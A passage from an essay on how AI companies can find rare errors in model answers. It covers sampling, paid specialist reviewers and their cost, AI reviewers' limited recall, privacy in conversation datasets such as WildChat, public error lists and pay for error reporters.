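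This requires a random sample of encounters, and public complaints aren't one, because people report some errors much more readily than others. It also fails if the checkers can't recognise certain errors at all. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) allows for imperfect checking, as long as every kind of failure can eventually be detected. To catch errors in Greenlandic, for example, a company needs a checker who reads the language.

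### Finding reviewers for neglected subjects

A company can fill such a gap most directly by paying a panel of specialists to grade a planned sample of answers. Suppose a pharmacist charges $60 an hour and can check 20 answers an hour, which comes to $3 an answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the company needs to check about 3,000 answers, which would cost about $9,000. That covers one subject, in one language, for one version of the model. Panel members also depend on the company for work, so they may hesitate to be very critical.

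AI reviewers cost much less than human ones but miss many problems. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of software usability, ChatGPT and Gemini together found 45.83% of the problems that human inspectors had found. Combining the inspectors with Gemini worked best, covering about 84% of the problems with 88% precision.

A sample of real conversations shows what people ask, but it raises privacy problems. According to ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), OpenAI's feedback system takes conversations only from users who have agreed to let them be used for training, and only a model reads them. That protects users, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. It also means a pharmacist can't check the conversations. Specialists could write realistic questions instead, if they can guess what patients ask.

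Companies could also publish large sets of answers so that many people can check each one. Two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are already public. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. But conversations sometimes include names or medical details, and the published ones may not be typical. Those in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site for comparing models, and Liu and colleagues note that they are shorter and include more ill-defined tasks.

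A public list of known errors would let a pharmacist see whether someone had already reported the dose, and add her own example. But someone has to maintain the list. When GitHub asked more than 500 maintainers of leading open-source projects how AI could help them, 60% wanted help with triage and 30% with finding duplicates. Some evidence also can't go on a public list. In the GPT-5.5 thread, support staff moved the conversation to a private request because they couldn't take the user's details on the forum.

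Most people who report errors do unpaid work for a company that profits from it. Public credit costs the company little and can help a specialist's career, but it is no use to a nurse who has to stay anonymous. Paying for each error attracts false reports, as happened with the bug bounties. An hourly rate avoids this because reviewers earn the same whether they find a mistake or confirm that an answer is right. The company then has to choose whom to hire, and it may not know which subjects it is neglecting.
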